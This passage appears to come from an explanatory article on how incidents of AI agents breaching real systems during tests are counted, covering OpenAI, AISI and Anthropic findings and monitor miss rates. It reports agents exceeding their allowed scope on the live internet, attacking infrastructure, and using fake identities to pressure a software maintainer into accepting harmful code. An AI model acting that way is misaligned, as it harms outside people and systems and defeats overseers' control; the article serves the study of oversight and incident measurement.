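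OpenAI had other safeguards, but they were not running in this test. It estimates that its monitors of the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both findings come from OpenAI's own tests after the event. An earlier alert might not have helped, since the test continued after the one on June 27. OpenAI has since changed both the detector and the response. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

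Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent records and more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than three people could read in six days at OpenAI. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A lot of evidence supports the broad sequence of events, but their counts of particular behaviours are less certain.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a figure that most incident reports lack: the number of runs without an incident. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests advanced models for the government. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Of these actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the following rates:

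| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be roughly 10% to 36%. For the other five models together, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7%. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort, so the 43 runs provide less information than 43 independent trials would.

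Unlike in the other cases, the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose. They had not specifically told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone, and no component enforced that boundary. In some runs, a configuration error also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped when they had the instructions they needed.

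In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on a person being careful, with no technical barrier as a backup.

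### Incidents without a denominator

Anthropic's records show how much an apparent rate depends on what is counted. Its first review missed a group of test runs that also had internet access. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found those runs, along with a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude took a closer look at the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access.

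| What the count includes | Total | Harmful runs found | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs in the July review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts that received a closer review | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

None of these figures measures how likely a model is to attack a real system when it gets the opportunity, because most of the transcripts come from work in which the model had no such opportunity or no reason to take it. Adding more of these transcripts lowers the measured rate without making any model safer.

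The number of incidents is uncertain too. The wider search found all four known incidents again, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, four out of four would support only a miss rate below about 53%. Even that bound is generous, because Anthropic knew what it was looking for. Anthropic also reports finding no other case of similar severity, but that finding is only as reliable as the search.

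Organisations affected by an incident often fail to notice it. The two that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions. Irregular has not said how many incidents occurred in its tests, according to The Record. A sudden run of disclosures can also occur because companies have started looking for incidents. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure in July and found incidents from as early as January.

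Researchers can measure a failure rate by recreating an incident and running it many times. In Anthropic's simulation of a broken task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The comparison is useful because all three models faced the same situation. However, the percentages may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

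The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Investigators need records of what the agent did, which tools it had and how its environment was set up. To calculate a miss rate, a company also has to record the dangerous actions its safeguards stopped.

Suppose the company behind the example service learns of ten breaches in a month. If its checker correctly blocked 990 other actions, the miss rate is 1%. If it correctly blocked only ten, the rate is 50%. A log that lists only the breaches would look the same in both cases.

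Even if the company records the actions its checker blocks, its records will still omit breaches that nobody noticed. The company could look for these by reviewing a random sample of the actions the checker allowed. But if there were ten breaches among nearly a million allowed actions, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one.
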